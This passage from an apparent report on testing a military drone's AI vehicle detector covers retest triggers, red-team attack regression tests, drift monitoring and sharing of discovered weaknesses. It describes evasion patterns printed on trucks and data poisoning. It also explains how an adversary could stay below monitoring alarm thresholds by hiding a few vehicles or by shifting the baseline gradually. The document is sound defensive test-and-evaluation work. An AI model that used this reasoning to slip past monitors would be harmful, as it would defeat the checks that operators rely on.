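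The red team needs to attack the first three remedies as it would attack a software defence. An enemy who notices the second pass may cover the truck on every side, so success under attack could fall below 0.80 again. If none of the remedies survives this test and nobody with authority over the missions will sign, the programme should not field the detector for that task.

### What should trigger a new test

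Test results apply to one version of the detector and one set of threats. DoD therefore requires the programme manager to state in the plan for maintaining the system what will trigger new operational and live fire tests after fielding. For the drone, at least four events should trigger new tests.

| Trigger | What a performance test may reveal | What an attack test may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The detector has become worse at finding one type of vehicle | An old pattern works again, or a new one works better |
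| New data feed | The new images differ from those in the training set | An intruder has another way to insert false or poisoned data |
| New sensor | Ordinary trucks look different to the detector | The enemy can deceive the new sensor, or exploit the way the system combines sensors |
| New threat report | Ordinary missions now include unfamiliar vehicles or decoys, or a countermeasure has made the detector less accurate | The reported method works on this detector |

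The case for repeating the performance test is weakest after a threat report, because the detector has not changed. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page of questions and answers on the rules, a programme should re-evaluate survivability, lethality and "potentially" effectiveness after a significant change in threats. But new enemy decoys also change what a crew meets on an ordinary mission, and the programme's response to them may slow the crew down. The programme should repeat both tests unless there is clearly neither effect.

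In an attack regression test, the team first replays its stored attacks to see whether any old weakness has returned. A specialist then designs a new attack on the changed detector, because the repaired Go-playing programs resisted old attacks but still lost to new ones.

Cost is the main objection to so much testing. A programme that retrains its detector every month cannot fly 152 missions each time. DoD tells test organisations to automate regression and security tests as far as possible, and computers can run the ordinary test sets and replay the stored attacks overnight, but designing the new attack still takes a specialist's time. The programme can fly missions only when laboratory results change by more than an agreed amount.

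Richard and colleagues point to a similar arrangement for medical devices, in which the US regulator approves a limited range of changes in advance. The drone programme might agree that retraining on more images from the same cameras needs only laboratory tests if recall for every vehicle type, with and without attack, stays within two points of its previous value. A new camera or network design would always require flight tests. This would save time, but nobody has validated the thresholds for this purpose. DOT&E may keep AI-enabled programmes under oversight until they have proved their process for testing updates, and could use that time to check the thresholds.

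The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) expects that, as development speeds up, programmes may repeat system tests without first repeating extensive tests of the model. This can save money on performance testing, because a flight shows directly whether the new version works. But it is a poor way to test resistance to attack, because the red team develops its patterns in the laboratory. If it skips that stage, it will fly with patterns designed for the old model.

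DoD also requires testers to review previously accepted data if later changes to hardware or software may have affected it. After retraining, the drone programme might keep its findings on the radio link but discard those on the printed pattern.

### What monitoring in service can detect

DoD requires a monitoring plan for the fielded system and timely detection of *data drift*, a gradual change in the system's inputs. Test organisations must also support automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. None of these provisions mentions recognising a deliberate attack.

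Monitoring works best for large changes that affect many images. Software can track brightness, the detector's confidence and the number of detections, which should reveal snow or a dirty lens. It can also run a sample of mission images through a stored copy of the tested model. If the copy and the fielded detector give different results, someone may have altered the model file. Richard and colleagues describe a similar comparison for agents, using a frozen copy of the certified system. But the comparison cannot reveal a printed pattern, because the stored and fielded models would both miss the truck.

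When an evasion attack succeeds, the detector finds nothing in the image, just as it finds nothing in thousands of images of empty fields. Suppose the fielded drones detect an average of 400 trucks a day. Random variation would typically move the daily total by about 20, so a monitor might raise an alarm only when the total falls by 60. An enemy who hides five truck-mounted launchers lowers the average to 395, which is too small a drop to trigger the alarm. If the monitor also keeps updating its baseline, an enemy who gradually hides more trucks may never trigger it.

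People can find some of these failures by checking a random sample of images in which the detector found nothing. If one such image in 1,000 contains a hidden truck, a daily check of 200 images has about an 18% chance of including at least one, rising to about 94% over two weeks. These figures assume that the images are independent and that the person checking recognises a patterned truck. The checks could therefore reveal that trucks are regularly being hidden, but would probably miss a single important movement. The detector's results can also be compared with reports from ground troops or other sensors, if someone sends those reports back to the programme.

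If a unit returns to an earlier version after an alarm, that version may perform better in the current weather but still be vulnerable to a pattern that the enemy already has. Each stored version should therefore have its own record of attack results, so that the unit knows which weakness it is accepting when it switches.

### Who should learn about a weakness

Reporting a weakness widely helps other programmes repair it. Several services may use detectors adapted from the same public model, so a pattern that defeats one may defeat the others. DoD says programmes and testers should send all their reports and supporting data to the Defense Technical Information Center, a central DoD archive. They must also follow classification rules, which limit access to classified data to people with both a clearance and a need to know.

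The argument for secrecy is stronger for AI models than for ordinary software. Researchers who find a software flaw often tell the supplier privately and publish the details once a repair is available. A model may never be repaired against a printed pattern, and publishing the details would then give the enemy a method that continues to work. But the enemy may discover the method independently, in which case secrecy mainly keeps the force's own crews and engineers from preparing for it.

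How widely a programme shares details of an attack can therefore depend on whether a repair exists. If retraining removes the weakness, the programme can give the attack images to other cleared developers at once, and consider wider publication after every unit has the new version. If retraining does not remove it, other programmes still need to know what kind of attack works, how it affects a mission and which tactics help against it. The red team can test the pattern on those programmes' detectors and send them the results, so that the pattern never leaves the red team's laboratory.

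The assurance case should not depend on the pattern staying secret. If it leaks, or troops find a similar one on a truck, the programme should treat this as a new threat report. The enemy could then attack a larger share of missions within weeks, so commanders need the success rate under attack before the retest is complete.
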